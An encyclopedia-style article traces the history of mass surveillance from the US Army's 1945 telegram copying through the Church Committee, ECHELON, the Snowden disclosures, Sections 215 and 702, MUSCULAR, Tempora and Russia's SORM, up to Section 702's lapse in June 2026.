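# Mass surveillance before large language models, and the influence of the Snowden disclosures on debates about AI and privacy

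## What mass surveillance is, and its history before 2013

Mass surveillance is the gathering or examining of records about a whole population or a large group, most of whom are not suspected of anything. It is decades older than large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The US Army began copying international telegrams in bulk in August 1945, 77 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 1964 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, was sorting those telegrams by computer. The most famous disclosures came in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large store of the agency's internal documents.

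| Date | Event | How people could get through the material |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | The Army starts copying international telegrams | Staff sort microfilm and paper tape by hand |
| By 1964 | Telegrams arrive at the NSA on magnetic tape | Computers pick out listed names; analysts read the matches |
| By 2001 | Five allied states intercept satellite traffic worldwide | Filters cut the volume; analysts read a small part of the rest |
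| By 2003 | A splitter copies internet traffic in an AT&T building | Programmable equipment selects messages by rule |
| June 2013 | Newspapers begin publishing Snowden's documents | Analysts search by phone number, address or keyword |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Anyone can ask a program, in ordinary words, what a text contains |

### The basic terms

Targeted surveillance starts with a suspect, as when detectives get a judge's permission to tap the phone of a man they believe is dealing in stolen goods. Mass surveillance starts with a stream of data or a database, which is then searched for people of interest. Schneier and Cohn (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough*, count individual wiretaps as targeted and taps on the internet's main cables as mass surveillance. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Cindy Cohn, a lawyer who spent years suing over NSA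 surveillance, are both critics of the programs. Governments often use the phrase more narrowly, for cases in which officials examine everybody's messages. If a computer copies a million emails and shows an analyst twelve of them, the narrow definition counts twelve emails as under surveillance and the wide one counts a million. Much of the argument over whether a program is mass surveillance arises because people are using different definitions.

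Bulk collection means acquiring a whole flow or set of data without first naming the people or accounts of interest. The Church Committee, a Senate committee led by Frank Church, investigated the US intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Its *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* compares the first step of the NSA's surveillance to a vacuum cleaner, because it takes in everything on the link being monitored. The collected data may be content, such as the words of a call or an email, or metadata, which is information about the communication, such as the number, time and length of a call listed on a phone bill.

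All this is part of signals intelligence, which covers intercepted communications, such as a foreign ministry's cables, and signals that carry no words, such as the pulses of a foreign radar.

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can read, summarize and answer questions about ordinary writing. If someone gives it a thousand emails and asks which writers seem about to leave their jobs, it will return a list even if no email contains the word "resign", though the list will include some mistakes.

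### Telegrams and watch lists

During the Second World War, censorship law gave military censors access to every international telegram entering or leaving the United States. That access was due to end with the war. On August 18, 1945, the Army sent two men to New York to ask the three big telegraph companies to let it keep copying foreign governments' messages. An official at ITT refused outright. The men persuaded Western Union, then returned to ITT three days later and suggested that the company would not want to be the only one to refuse. According to the Church Committee, the companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The executives were willing to ignore that advice if the Attorney General would protect the companies from the consequences. The program, later codenamed SHAMROCK, was running within weeks and lasted until May 1975.

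RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international messages, while Western Union handed over only certain foreign traffic. For the first eighteen years, the material came on microfilm and paper tape, which one former NSA official described to the committee as "literally miles and miles and miles of punched tape". People sorted it by hand to find foreign messages. Several witnesses thought there had probably been too much material to select messages by content.

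RCA began keeping its traffic on magnetic tape in 1963. The NSA had inherited SHAMROCK on its founding in 1952, and by 1964 it could run RCA's tapes through a computer to pull out whatever matched its selection criteria. Couriers carried the tapes to NSA headquarters in Maryland and back to New York the same day. From 1966 the copying took place in a Manhattan office that the CIA had rented under the guise of a television tape company. In the last two or three years of the program, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

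The government had been receiving ordinary Americans' telegrams for nearly two decades before anyone could readily search them by name. That changed in 1964 because of a business decision about storage. The legal position and the agreement with the companies stayed the same, and the companies never asked what the NSA was extracting. The machine sorting of telegrams is a precedent for the idea that a new way of reading can transform an old collection.

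The names came from watch lists, the NSA's term for the words, people and organizations that analysts used to select intercepted messages. In the early 1960s the NSA used these lists to track travel to Cuba and to protect the President. The lists grew after October 1967, when an Army general, William Yarborough, asked the NSA for any sign that foreign governments were influencing American peace groups and "Black Power" organizations. Between 1967 and 1973, other agencies, especially the FBI, supplied most of the roughly 1,200 American names. In 1969 the NSA gave the work a charter and a codename, MINARET, and told its staff to keep the agency's name off the resulting reports. It issued about 2,000 reports, roughly a tenth of which drew on messages between two Americans. Most of the intercepted messages were personal and innocuous, and the Church Committee found no evidence of significant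 foreign support for, or control of, the domestic groups.

SHAMROCK and MINARET combined mass and targeted surveillance, because the NSA collected communications indiscriminately and then selected from them by name. A drug investigation in the same years also combined the two. The Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs wanted to hear calls to South America from a few public phone booths in New York City but concluded that it could not legally tap them, so it asked the NSA for help. The NSA monitored the international circuits that carried the calls. This also gave it access to calls from cities all over the United States, because the phone system switched them through New York. The investigation led to a second watch list, which named 450 Americans.

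The NSA argued that it had picked up Americans' messages only on channels it was already monitoring for foreign intelligence, and the committee agreed that the record supported this, except for the South American circuits. The agency's general counsel held that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, did not restrict such work. When Attorney General Elliot Richardson questioned the legality of the lists in October 1973, the NSA's director, Lew Allen, replied that the agency had collected the Americans' messages as "an incidental and unintended act". That description fits the NSA's bulk interception fairly well, but not the lists, because somebody had put those names on them. US agencies still speak of incidental collection when they acquire the communications of people who are not targets, either because those people were in contact with a target or because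 the system collected their messages alongside a target's.

### The Church Committee and the 1978 law

The committee had difficulty getting information about SHAMROCK from the NSA. It asked about the program in June 1975 and got no confirmation. In July it sent written questions and was told that the subject was too sensitive for anyone but Senator Church and his vice chairman, John Tower. Newspapers published some details in July and August, and the NSA gave its first detailed briefing in September. The executive branch refused to send witnesses to a public session, so Church read the committee's account into the record on November 6, 1975. The NSA had objected to the account's publication but had raised no specific objection to its accuracy. Thirty-eight years before Snowden, Americans therefore had official confirmation of a bulk interception program, with dates, company names and volumes.

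The Church Committee also found that records gathered for one purpose had become available to another agency for a different one. Until 1974 the NSA kept files on about 75,000 US citizens, often only because an intercepted message had mentioned their names. The committee accepted that the NSA had built the files for legitimate foreign intelligence work and saw no reason to think its staff had misused them. But for at least thirteen years CIA employees had worked full-time in the files without NSA supervision, during a period when the CIA was running an unlawful domestic program against some of the people in them.

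Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The act set up a special court, which meets in secret, and generally required agencies to get an order from that court before conducting electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The main rules for collection abroad came from the President, in Executive Order 12333 of 1981.

### ECHELON and the limits of reading

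The next disclosures mostly concerned satellites. In 1988 the journalist Duncan Campbell described a network called ECHELON, based partly on what Margaret Newsham, a former employee of the defense contractor Lockheed, had said. Press reports multiplied in the late 1990s, and in July 2000 the European Parliament set up a committee to investigate whether the network existed.

The committee's investigators had no inside documents of the kind Snowden later released, so they worked from clues: the size and type of antennas at known sites, declassified American papers, and statements by former intelligence staff. The rapporteur, Gerhard Schmid, concluded in *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception* (2001) that the existence of a system run by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand was "no longer in doubt", and that it intercepted private and commercial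 traffic. He was more doubtful about its reach. In regions with heavy traffic, only a very small share of communications went by satellite. The five states had only limited access to cables and radio, and because people had to do the final analysis, the number of staff set a further limit. Schmid judged it impossible in practice to monitor all communications exhaustively and in detail, however large the budget.

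Two of those limits concern access and one concerns reading. In 2001, they together gave European citizens some real, if accidental, protection. Schmid still urged people to encrypt their email, and he argued that a system which intercepted communications permanently and at random would violate the European Convention on Human Rights. Journalists had often alleged that the network stole business secrets for American firms, but the committee could not substantiate a single case. The Parliament adopted the resolution on September 5, 2001, by 367 votes to 154, with 34 abstentions (European Parliament, *Echelon interception system*, 2001). The September 11 attacks six days later transformed the political setting.

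### Data banks and the fear of the dossier

Besides intercepting communications, governments held enormous numbers of records that people had supplied themselves on tax forms and benefit claims. From the 1960s, computers made it conceivable to combine these records.

In the mid-1960s, economists and federal budget officials proposed a National Data Center to bring together machine-readable data scattered among the census, tax and social security agencies. Supporters argued that it would give researchers better statistics and save money by reducing duplication, without gathering anything the government did not already have. Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who held hearings in 1966, led the opposition in Congress. Opponents argued that keeping the files separate protected citizens, because a clerk who wanted a full picture of one person had to write to a dozen offices. The government never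 built the center, but congressional committees continued to hold hearings about national data banks, credit bureaus and computers, as CaveBear's *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* recounts.

The most lasting product of that debate was the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which an advisory committee under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation completed in 1973. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was a member. Probably most of the members began without any sense of urgency. After hearing more than a hundred witnesses they concluded that computers were making it easier for record systems to affect people, and harder for people to affect record systems. They proposed five rules:

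- No system of personal records may be secret in its very existence.
- People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how an organization uses it.
- People must be able to stop an organization from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct a record.
- Organizations must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their intended use, and must guard against misuse.

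These rules shaped the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' files on individuals, and much of the privacy law that followed. They fit badly with intelligence work. While Ware's committee was writing that no record system's existence should be secret, the NSA was still collecting telegram tapes in Manhattan. The department did not see computers mainly as a danger, and its secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote in the foreword that Medicare would be impossible to run without them.

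Ware's committee reported that people feared officials would use the Social Security number to assemble dossiers from fragments in widely separate systems. The committee said this was technically harder than most laymen realized, but still recommended limits on the number's use because each new use made such dossiers easier to assemble.

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a program called Total Information Awareness under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser. It was meant to search travel, financial, medical and other records, in private and government hands, for patterns that might precede a terrorist attack. Defenders saw it as the obvious lesson of September 11, because the hijackers had left traces in many databases and nobody had put them together. Critics saw it as a revival of the National Data Center proposal, with surveillance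 now the stated aim. Congress cut off its funding in 2003. The objections had been to the plan to search everyone's records, and they did not stop the collection of communications, which was already under way in secret.

### The President's Surveillance Program

In the weeks after September 11, 2001, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked NSA director Michael Hayden on behalf of the White House whether the NSA could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could do nothing more within its existing authority. When asked what he might do with more authority, he described what would be useful and technically feasible, and President George W. Bush authorized a set of new activities in a single secret document. This account comes from the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), for which the Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community interviewed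 about 200 people. Several of the most important officials, including Tenet, declined to be interviewed or did not reply.

The program let the NSA conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States without an order from the court that Congress had created in 1978. The President renewed it about every 45 days. For each renewal, CIA analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, at first without knowing what it was for. Tenet's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph stating that the terrorists could and would strike again in the United States. He recalled that a senior White House official had first given him the text. Justice Department lawyers reviewed each assessment and advised on whether the threat still made warrantless searches reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. Some of the department's lawyers later doubted that parts of the program were legal. In 2004 the resulting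 dispute led senior officials at the Justice Department and the FBI to consider resigning, and the White House agreed to modify the program.

Officials defended it as an emergency measure with a narrow aim. They eventually admitted intercepting international calls and emails when they had a reasonable basis to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group, and they named this the Terrorist Surveillance Program. This part may have been targeted surveillance, but the same presidential document also authorized what the Inspectors General could describe in public only as "Other Intelligence Activities". The catalog entry for the fuller version of their review, the ACLU's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2016), lists the content of phone and internet communications, metadata for both, and location information among the kinds of records involved. One of the undisclosed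 activities was the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

### What the public knew before Snowden

Newspapers had reported much of this years before 2013. On December 16, 2005, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau of The New York Times reported that the NSA was listening to Americans' international calls without warrants. The Times had held the story for a year at the government's urging. The President confirmed the eavesdropping within days. In May 2006, USA Today reported that the agency had built a database of tens of millions of Americans' phone records with the help of telephone companies, but the government did not confirm this.

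The strongest physical evidence came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician. In January 2006 he brought company documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco. Klein had maintained the equipment that connected AT&T's network to the rest of the internet, in a building on Folsom Street. According to Cohn's *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'*, the documents showed that fiber-optic cables ran from the seventh floor to a cabinet on the sixth, where a splitter divided the light into two identical streams. One stream went back upstairs and on to its destination, and the other went to Room 641A, which only people with NSA clearance could enter. Messages still arrived as usual, so neither sender nor recipient could have noticed the copying.

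Klein could prove that a full copy of the traffic entered the room, but he had no clearance for the work inside, so he could not say what the NSA kept or read. To assess how far the surveillance extended beyond that room, the EFF turned to J. Scott Marcus, a former technology adviser at the US communications regulator. According to EFF's *AT&T's Role in Dragnet Surveillance of Millions of Its Customers*, which summarizes both men's testimony, the installation was consistent with 15 to 20 similar sites around the country, more than anyone would need to catch international traffic alone, and probably well over half of AT&T's purely domestic traffic was going to the NSA. That was an expert's inference from one site and some engineering documents. Klein went further in places. In his statement in CorpWatch's *US: AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, he noted that the plans for the room dated from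 four months after DARPA began awarding contracts for Total Information Awareness, though the timing proves little.

The press took Klein's allegations seriously but did not treat them as proven. Government Executive's *Telecom giant pulled into domestic eavesdropping controversy* (2006) called them some of the most detailed to date, "if true". Officials continued to describe a small program aimed at a few dangerous people. In a 2007 interview quoted in Cooney's *Whistleblower Mark Klein, who brought NSA's mass surveillance of Americans to light* (2025), Klein replied that the nature of the equipment showed the agency was looking at the domestic communications of millions of people. Neither side could settle the matter in public because the necessary documents were secret. In 2008 Congress passed an act that protected the phone companies from lawsuits, ending the EFF's case against AT&T.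 The same act authorized part of the warrantless collection under what is now known as Section 702.

That secrecy also had legal consequences. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, a challenge to the 2008 act, because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who had brought it could only speculate that the government was intercepting their calls. Snowden's documents began to appear less than four months later. They provided direct evidence, including court orders, program names and the agencies' own counts. One NSA presentation summarized the agency's ambition in slogans that ran from "Collect it All" to "Know it All". Schneier and Cohn point out that the government officially confirmed the phone-records program only after those disclosures, seven years after USA Today had reported it.

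## How states collected communications in bulk

### The disclosures of June 2013

By the spring of 2013 Snowden was working at an NSA site in Hawaii for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. He had already written anonymously to the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the filmmaker Laura Poitras, and in May he flew to Hong Kong with copies of the agency's documents. Greenwald, Poitras and Ewen MacAskill of The Guardian met him there in early June. Barton Gellman of The Washington Post had received some of the material separately. On June 5 The Guardian published a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls every day. The next day both newspapers reported on PRISM, a program for obtaining emails and other messages from American internet companies. Snowden identified himself on June 9. US prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act,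 and on June 23 he flew to Moscow, where he has lived since.

Americans still disagree about whether Edward Snowden did the country a service. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee said he had taken about 1.5 million documents and concluded that most had nothing to do with individual privacy. His defenders reply that years of lawsuits and questions in Congress had failed to make the phone-records program public.

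The government soon confirmed that program and the one behind PRISM. The best accounts of both come from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five members from both parties, which saw classified documents and published a long report on each program. According to the board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), almost everything the government had released by then concerned programs that had already leaked. For most other programs, the public still depends on Snowden's documents and the reporters who read them.

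The table shows how the main programs worked around 2013, with Russia's system for comparison.

| Program | Point of access | What it took | How long the data stayed | Authority and approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US phone records | American phone companies | Records of nearly all calls, without the words | Five years | Section 215; court order about every 90 days |
| PRISM | American internet companies | Messages to and from chosen accounts | Usually five years | Section 702; yearly court approval of the rules |
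| Upstream | Main cables inside the United States | Calls and internet traffic linked to chosen numbers and addresses | Two years for internet traffic | Section 702; yearly court approval of the rules |
| MUSCULAR | Links between Google and Yahoo data centers abroad | Messages, files and metadata | A few days, longer for selected items | Executive Order 12333; no court |
| SOMALGET | The Bahamian mobile network | Sound of nearly every mobile call | 30 days | Executive Order 12333; no court |
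| Tempora | Undersea cables landing in Britain | Content and metadata | Three days for content, 30 for metadata | British law of 2000; a minister's warrant |
| SORM | Equipment in Russian operators' networks | Calls, messages and internet traffic | Since 2018, up to six months for content | Russian law; a court order that the operator does not see |

### Phone records under Section 215

The phone companies already kept the records that the NSA wanted, because they needed them for billing. Each record showed the two numbers, the date and time, and the length of the call. The companies sent new records to the NSA every day, and the agency stored them in a central database. Analysts had to start each search from a number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism.

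The NSA had run this collection on the President's authority alone since late 2001. In May 2006 the FISA court, a special court created in 1978, began approving it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because terrorists' calls were among the records and nobody could say in advance which ones they were. The court accepted this, but no judge wrote an opinion explaining why the law allowed the program until August 29, 2013, seven years after the first approval and twelve weeks after The Guardian's article.

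A majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought the court had been wrong. The records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the companies handed them over. The majority argued that if every American's calls are relevant to counterterrorism, the word "relevant" no longer limits anything. They also pointed out that the section covered records a company already held, whereas these orders required new records every day. The majority added that the section authorized the FBI to obtain records and did not mention the NSA. The other two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, considered the government's reading of the law reasonable. The whole board agreed that officials had acted in good faith.

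The court had heard only from the government's lawyers. Former FISA court judges told the board that they had been comfortable with this when deciding whether to allow surveillance of one suspect, but that hearing somebody argue the other side would have helped a great deal when deciding whether to approve a whole new program.

### PRISM and upstream collection under Section 702

Under Section 702 the government first chooses targets, who must be foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad, and then acquires their communications. To tap one suspect's phone under the 1978 law, officials must show a judge probable cause that the suspect is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702 the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence instead sign a yearly certification that lists the categories of information they want, such as international terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.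 The FISA court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets and handling Americans' data, but it does not see the targets' names. The government need not show that a target has done anything wrong, so the target might be a terrorist or an official who happens to know about a weapons program.

The categories can grow. In 2024 Congress added the international drug trade to the legal definition of foreign intelligence, and in April 2025 the court approved a certification for it, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

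Once an analyst has chosen a target, the NSA needs a selector, an identifier such as the target's phone number or email address. A selector cannot be a keyword like "bomb" or a person's name. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) explains that the government then has two ways of getting the communications.

With PRISM, the FBI sends the selector to an American internet company on the NSA's behalf, and the company must hand over communications to and from that selector. The leaked slides named nine companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple, and one slide described collection "directly from the servers". Early news stories therefore reported that the NSA could access the companies' computers at will. The companies denied this, and the board's account supports them, since it describes companies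 supplying data from particular accounts at the government's request. In mid-2011 PRISM supplied 91 percent of the internet communications that the NSA acquired under Section 702.

Upstream collection takes place on the internet's main cables, at points like the AT&T building where Mark Klein worked. The companies that run the cables must help. Equipment is designed to first filter out traffic between two people in the United States. It then screens the rest for selectors, and only traffic that passes both stages enters the NSA's databases. As of 2011, the NSA was collecting about 26.5 million pieces of internet traffic a year this way.

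The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board describes two ways the collection brought in messages of people who were not targets. One was that the screening matched any message containing a selector, including a message between two other people that mentioned a target's email address. The NSA stopped acquiring these messages, called "about" communications, in 2017.

The other complication was that the equipment acquired whole "transactions", meaning data that travel across the internet together. A transaction was usually one email, but about a tenth held several messages, as when someone's inbox loads on a screen. If one message matched, the NSA received all of them. For more than two years the FISA court did not understand this, because the government had not explained the difference between a transaction and a communication. When the court learned of it in 2011, it ruled part of the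 program unconstitutional, and the NSA tightened its rules.

The filter for domestic traffic also made mistakes, because an email from Chicago to Miami may travel through a server abroad. The government conceded that up to 0.197 percent of single messages could be wholly domestic, which the court calculated might come to tens of thousands of messages a year.

### "Collect", "target" and "incidental"

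In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, and added, "Not wittingly." When the phone-records program became public three months later, he compared the database to a library and said that collecting an American's data meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it. He later said instead that he had misunderstood which program Wyden meant.

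Clapper's library comparison resembles definitions that the government had used for decades, though many people concluded that he had lied. Under Defense Department rules from 1982, electronic data counted as "collected" only once someone had processed it into intelligible form. An official could therefore say truthfully that the government had not collected a recording it had stored on tape, as long as nobody had played it. The department dropped that definition in 2016, and its general rules now count information as collected when an agency receives it.

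Officials also use "target" in a special sense, to mean the user of a selector from whom, or about whom, they want information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence counts a group or a foreign power as one target, so the yearly total is not exactly a count of people. The number of people whose messages the government acquires must be many times larger than that total, because every target writes to other people.

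Officials call what they acquire from those other people "incidental". The board illustrates the process with an invented terrorist, John Target, who lives abroad and has an email account with an American company. Suppose a woman in Ohio is renting out an apartment in his city and emails him about the deposit. If officials acquired her email, they would call it incidental.

1. An NSA analyst records why the agency believes that Target is a foreigner abroad with information in a certified category. His email address becomes a selector.
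2. The FBI sends the address to the email company. The company must supply everything that Target sends and receives until the government withdraws the request.
3. The company hands over the woman's email with the rest. It enters the NSA's systems, and the CIA and the FBI may receive copies.
4. The email usually stays there for about five years, whether or not it has any intelligence value and whether or not anyone reads it.
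5. If an analyst uses it in a report, the report normally calls her "a U.S. person". Another agency can ask for her name if it can show that it needs to know.

No judge considered the woman's case, because she was never a target. The law forbids officials to choose John Target as a pretext for reading her mail. But the word "incidental" can mislead, because the government intends to acquire everything that Target's correspondents send him, and some of them will be Americans. It has never published an estimate of how many. In a fact sheet, the House Intelligence Committee Democrats present the same arrangement as reassuring, saying that the government captures an American's information only when one of its foreign targets is talking to, or about, that person. That is normally the case, although the board also found errors, such as a mistake about a target's nationality.

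The meaning of "bulk" was also disputed. The board held that Section 702 is not a bulk program, however large it becomes, because every acquisition starts from an individual target. In January 2014 President Barack Obama issued a directive that defined bulk collection as acquiring large quantities of data without using identifiers or search terms. Its limits on bulk collection did not apply to data that an agency held temporarily to pick out targeted messages. PRISM is plainly targeted by these definitions, and upstream is targeted too. Critics object that upstream equipment must examine the messages of everyone using the cable to find the ones it keeps, which makes it mass surveillance in the wide sense.

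### Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333

The NSA mostly does not need court approval to collect communications outside the United States when it is not targeting Americans. Executive Order 12333 lets the executive branch approve its own operations, under guidelines that the Attorney General signs. Congress knows much less about the details of these programs, and there is no public count of their targets.

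Large internet companies keep copies of their users' data in several countries. In 2013 Google and Yahoo moved such copies between data centers over private fiber-optic links, and much of that traffic was unencrypted. The Washington Post reported in October 2013 that the NSA and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, were tapping such links from a point outside the United States, in a program called MUSCULAR. According to one leaked document, the program produced more than 181 million new records in thirty days, including both metadata and content. A British buffer stored three to five days of incoming traffic before overwriting it, and the agencies kept whatever their filters selected.

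If the woman in Ohio had written to a Google account, the NSA could have acquired her email through PRISM, after the certification and a formal demand to Google. It could also have acquired a copy of the same email from a cable abroad, without the certification or the demand. Google did not know about the tapping and was furious. The NSA denied using the executive order to get around the limits on collection at home, and said that it sought only valid foreign intelligence targets. Even if that was true of every search its staff made, the legal protection for an American's message depended on which copy the agency obtained.

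SOMALGET was closer to the popular idea of mass surveillance than anything else in the Snowden documents. The Intercept reported in May 2014 that the NSA was recording nearly every mobile phone call made in the Bahamas and storing the audio for thirty days. Analysts could therefore listen to calls made before they had any reason to be interested in the caller. The NSA apparently gained access through equipment that the Bahamas had accepted for lawful wiretaps by American drug investigators, and the Bahamian government did not know. The documents named drug traffickers and people smugglers as the intelligence targets. The Bahamas was friendly to the United States and had fewer than 400,000 residents. A related program collected only call metadata in larger countries, including Mexico and Kenya, which suggests that the volume of audio was still an obstacle.

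### Britain's Tempora

Many of the cables between Europe and North America come ashore in Britain. GCHQ attached probes to them, with the cooperation of the companies that ran them, and built a system that could store the traffic temporarily so analysts could search it. By 2012, according to The Guardian's reports, the agency had taps on more than 200 cables and could process data from 46 of them at once. A filter first discarded bulky traffic of little interest, such as film downloads, which cut the volume by about 30 percent. The system then kept the content for three days and the metadata for 30 days. Around 300 GCHQ analysts and 250 NSA analysts worked on the material that the searches selected.

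The authority came from the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. A senior minister, usually the Foreign Secretary, signed a warrant for a whole cable and attached a certificate describing what analysts could look for. No judge took part. The warrants were for "external" communications, meaning those with one end outside the British Isles. In a 2014 court statement, the senior security official Charles Farr explained that even a British person's Google search or public Facebook post could count as external, because the company's servers were abroad.

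The British government would neither confirm nor deny that Tempora existed, but it defended bulk interception in general. Officials said GCHQ had to intercept a great deal because nothing marks a message as coming from an unknown plotter, and because internet traffic breaks into packets that may take different routes and must be reassembled. David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined about sixty case studies in 2016 and accepted that bulk interception had proved useful in operations. According to his review, it supplied material for nearly half of GCHQ's intelligence reports. Anderson was assessing usefulness and did not claim to settle whether the intrusion was proportionate.

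### Russia's SORM

Russia has operated an interception system called SORM since the 1990s, first for telephones and then for the internet. Operators must install the equipment at their own expense and connect it to the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the Soviet KGB. An FSB officer needs a court order to intercept someone's communications but does not have to show it to the operator, and can start the interception from the agency's own terminal, so the operator may never know whose messages the FSB is reading. American companies see the demands they receive under Section 702 and can challenge them in court. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights found, in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, that the FSB's direct access made the system particularly prone to abuse. A law that took effect in 2018 requires operators to store the content of calls and messages for up to six months,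 and phone companies to store metadata for three years. In April 2014 Snowden, by then living in Moscow, asked Vladimir Putin on live television whether Russia intercepted and stored the communications of millions of people. Putin replied that Russian law did not permit surveillance on such a scale.

### How useful the collection was

In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the two newly exposed programs had helped to disrupt more than fifty terrorist plots. Within months, officials acknowledged that nearly all the cases had relied on Section 702, so the figure did not hold for the phone records program.

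The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the phone-records program had shown "minimal value". It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent several thousand dollars to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

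The records had two more modest uses. They supplied extra leads about people whom investigators already suspected, though these leads mostly duplicated what the FBI had gathered itself. They also helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection, so agents could work on something else. Brand and Collins Cook thought the majority was asking for the wrong kind of proof. They argued that a database that lets investigators check a suspect's contacts within hours of an attack may be worth having even if no such emergency has yet occurred. This argument is reasonable, but it is difficult to test and could justify keeping almost any database. The majority replied that a program holding the calling records of nearly everyone in the country needed strong evidence that it worked.

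Congress ended the bulk program in 2015 with the USA Freedom Act, under which the companies kept the records and the NSA could request those connected to a particular suspect's number. The agency still received 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates, according to a later study by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Official statistics listed only 11 targets for 2018, but that year's records covered more than 19 million phone numbers because the law also let the agency request the records of a target's contacts.

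The reduced program cost about $100 million over four years and contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Setzer (2020) recounts in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that only two of those reports gave the FBI anything it did not already have. After one, agents looked into a person and took no further action. The other concerned a phone number that American authorities already knew about, and led them to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The NSA suspended the program in early 2019, after it had repeatedly received records it had no right to hold. This is the clearest evidence about any of the programs, because the board could count the results and compare them with the cost. However, it concerns call metadata and cannot be assumed to apply to programs that acquire content.

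The same board viewed Section 702 much more favorably. It found the information "valuable and effective" in protecting the country and producing foreign intelligence. It reviewed about fifty counterterrorism cases in which the program had played a part, and in roughly thirty of them, Section 702 information first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot. The board had privacy concerns, especially about incidental collection and searches for Americans' messages, but saw no evidence of intentional abuse. Both sides take its findings seriously because three of its five members had just recommended ending the phone-records program.

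The government's most common figure is now that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, the President's daily intelligence summary, relies on information from Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) traces this figure to a report by the broadcaster NPR. Earlier official versions gave the share of articles in the brief that contained any Section 702 information. The current figure is good evidence that intelligence staff use the program constantly, but it does not show how often the information was essential or whether the agencies could have obtained it under an individual court order. It also does not separate foreigners' messages from Americans', which matters because most critics in Congress accept the foreign collection and want a warrant only for searches aimed at Americans.

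Supporters believe that the numbers do not fully measure what is at stake. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes Section 702 as one of the most critical surveillance authorities and says that it has saved lives. Critics worry that a useful program keeps growing. In testimony published by the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, Goitein (2026) argues that Congress vastly expanded the program's possible reach in 2024. The amended law covers service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, but exempts places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. That could include many ordinary businesses, such as the landlord of an office building with a server room, though the law does not show how many the government has approached.

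The program has grown. The government estimated that it had 89,138 targets in 2013, the year of Snowden's disclosures. The number was 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025, almost four times the 2013 figure. Official reports attribute such changes to events abroad, new priorities and technology, but do not specify how much each contributed.

### Section 702 after the lapse of June 2026

Congress has never made Section 702 permanent. It last extended the law in April 2024, for two years, and later postponed the deadline to June 2026. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that many Democrats who had supported the program withdrew their votes for renewal when President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. A last attempt at a short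 extension failed in the House, according to ABC News' *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026), and the law lapsed on June 12.

Collection continued the next day. The law's transition rules keep existing court authorizations in force until they expire, and the FISA court had approved a one-year certification in March. The order was still secret in June, so the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) relies on statements by lawmakers and their aides as evidence that it exists. Companies must still obey the demands they have received, and they remain protected from lawsuits. Some commentators thought a company might refuse anyway. The FISA court dealt with a similar question in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired, and ruled that it could still enforce demands made under that law.

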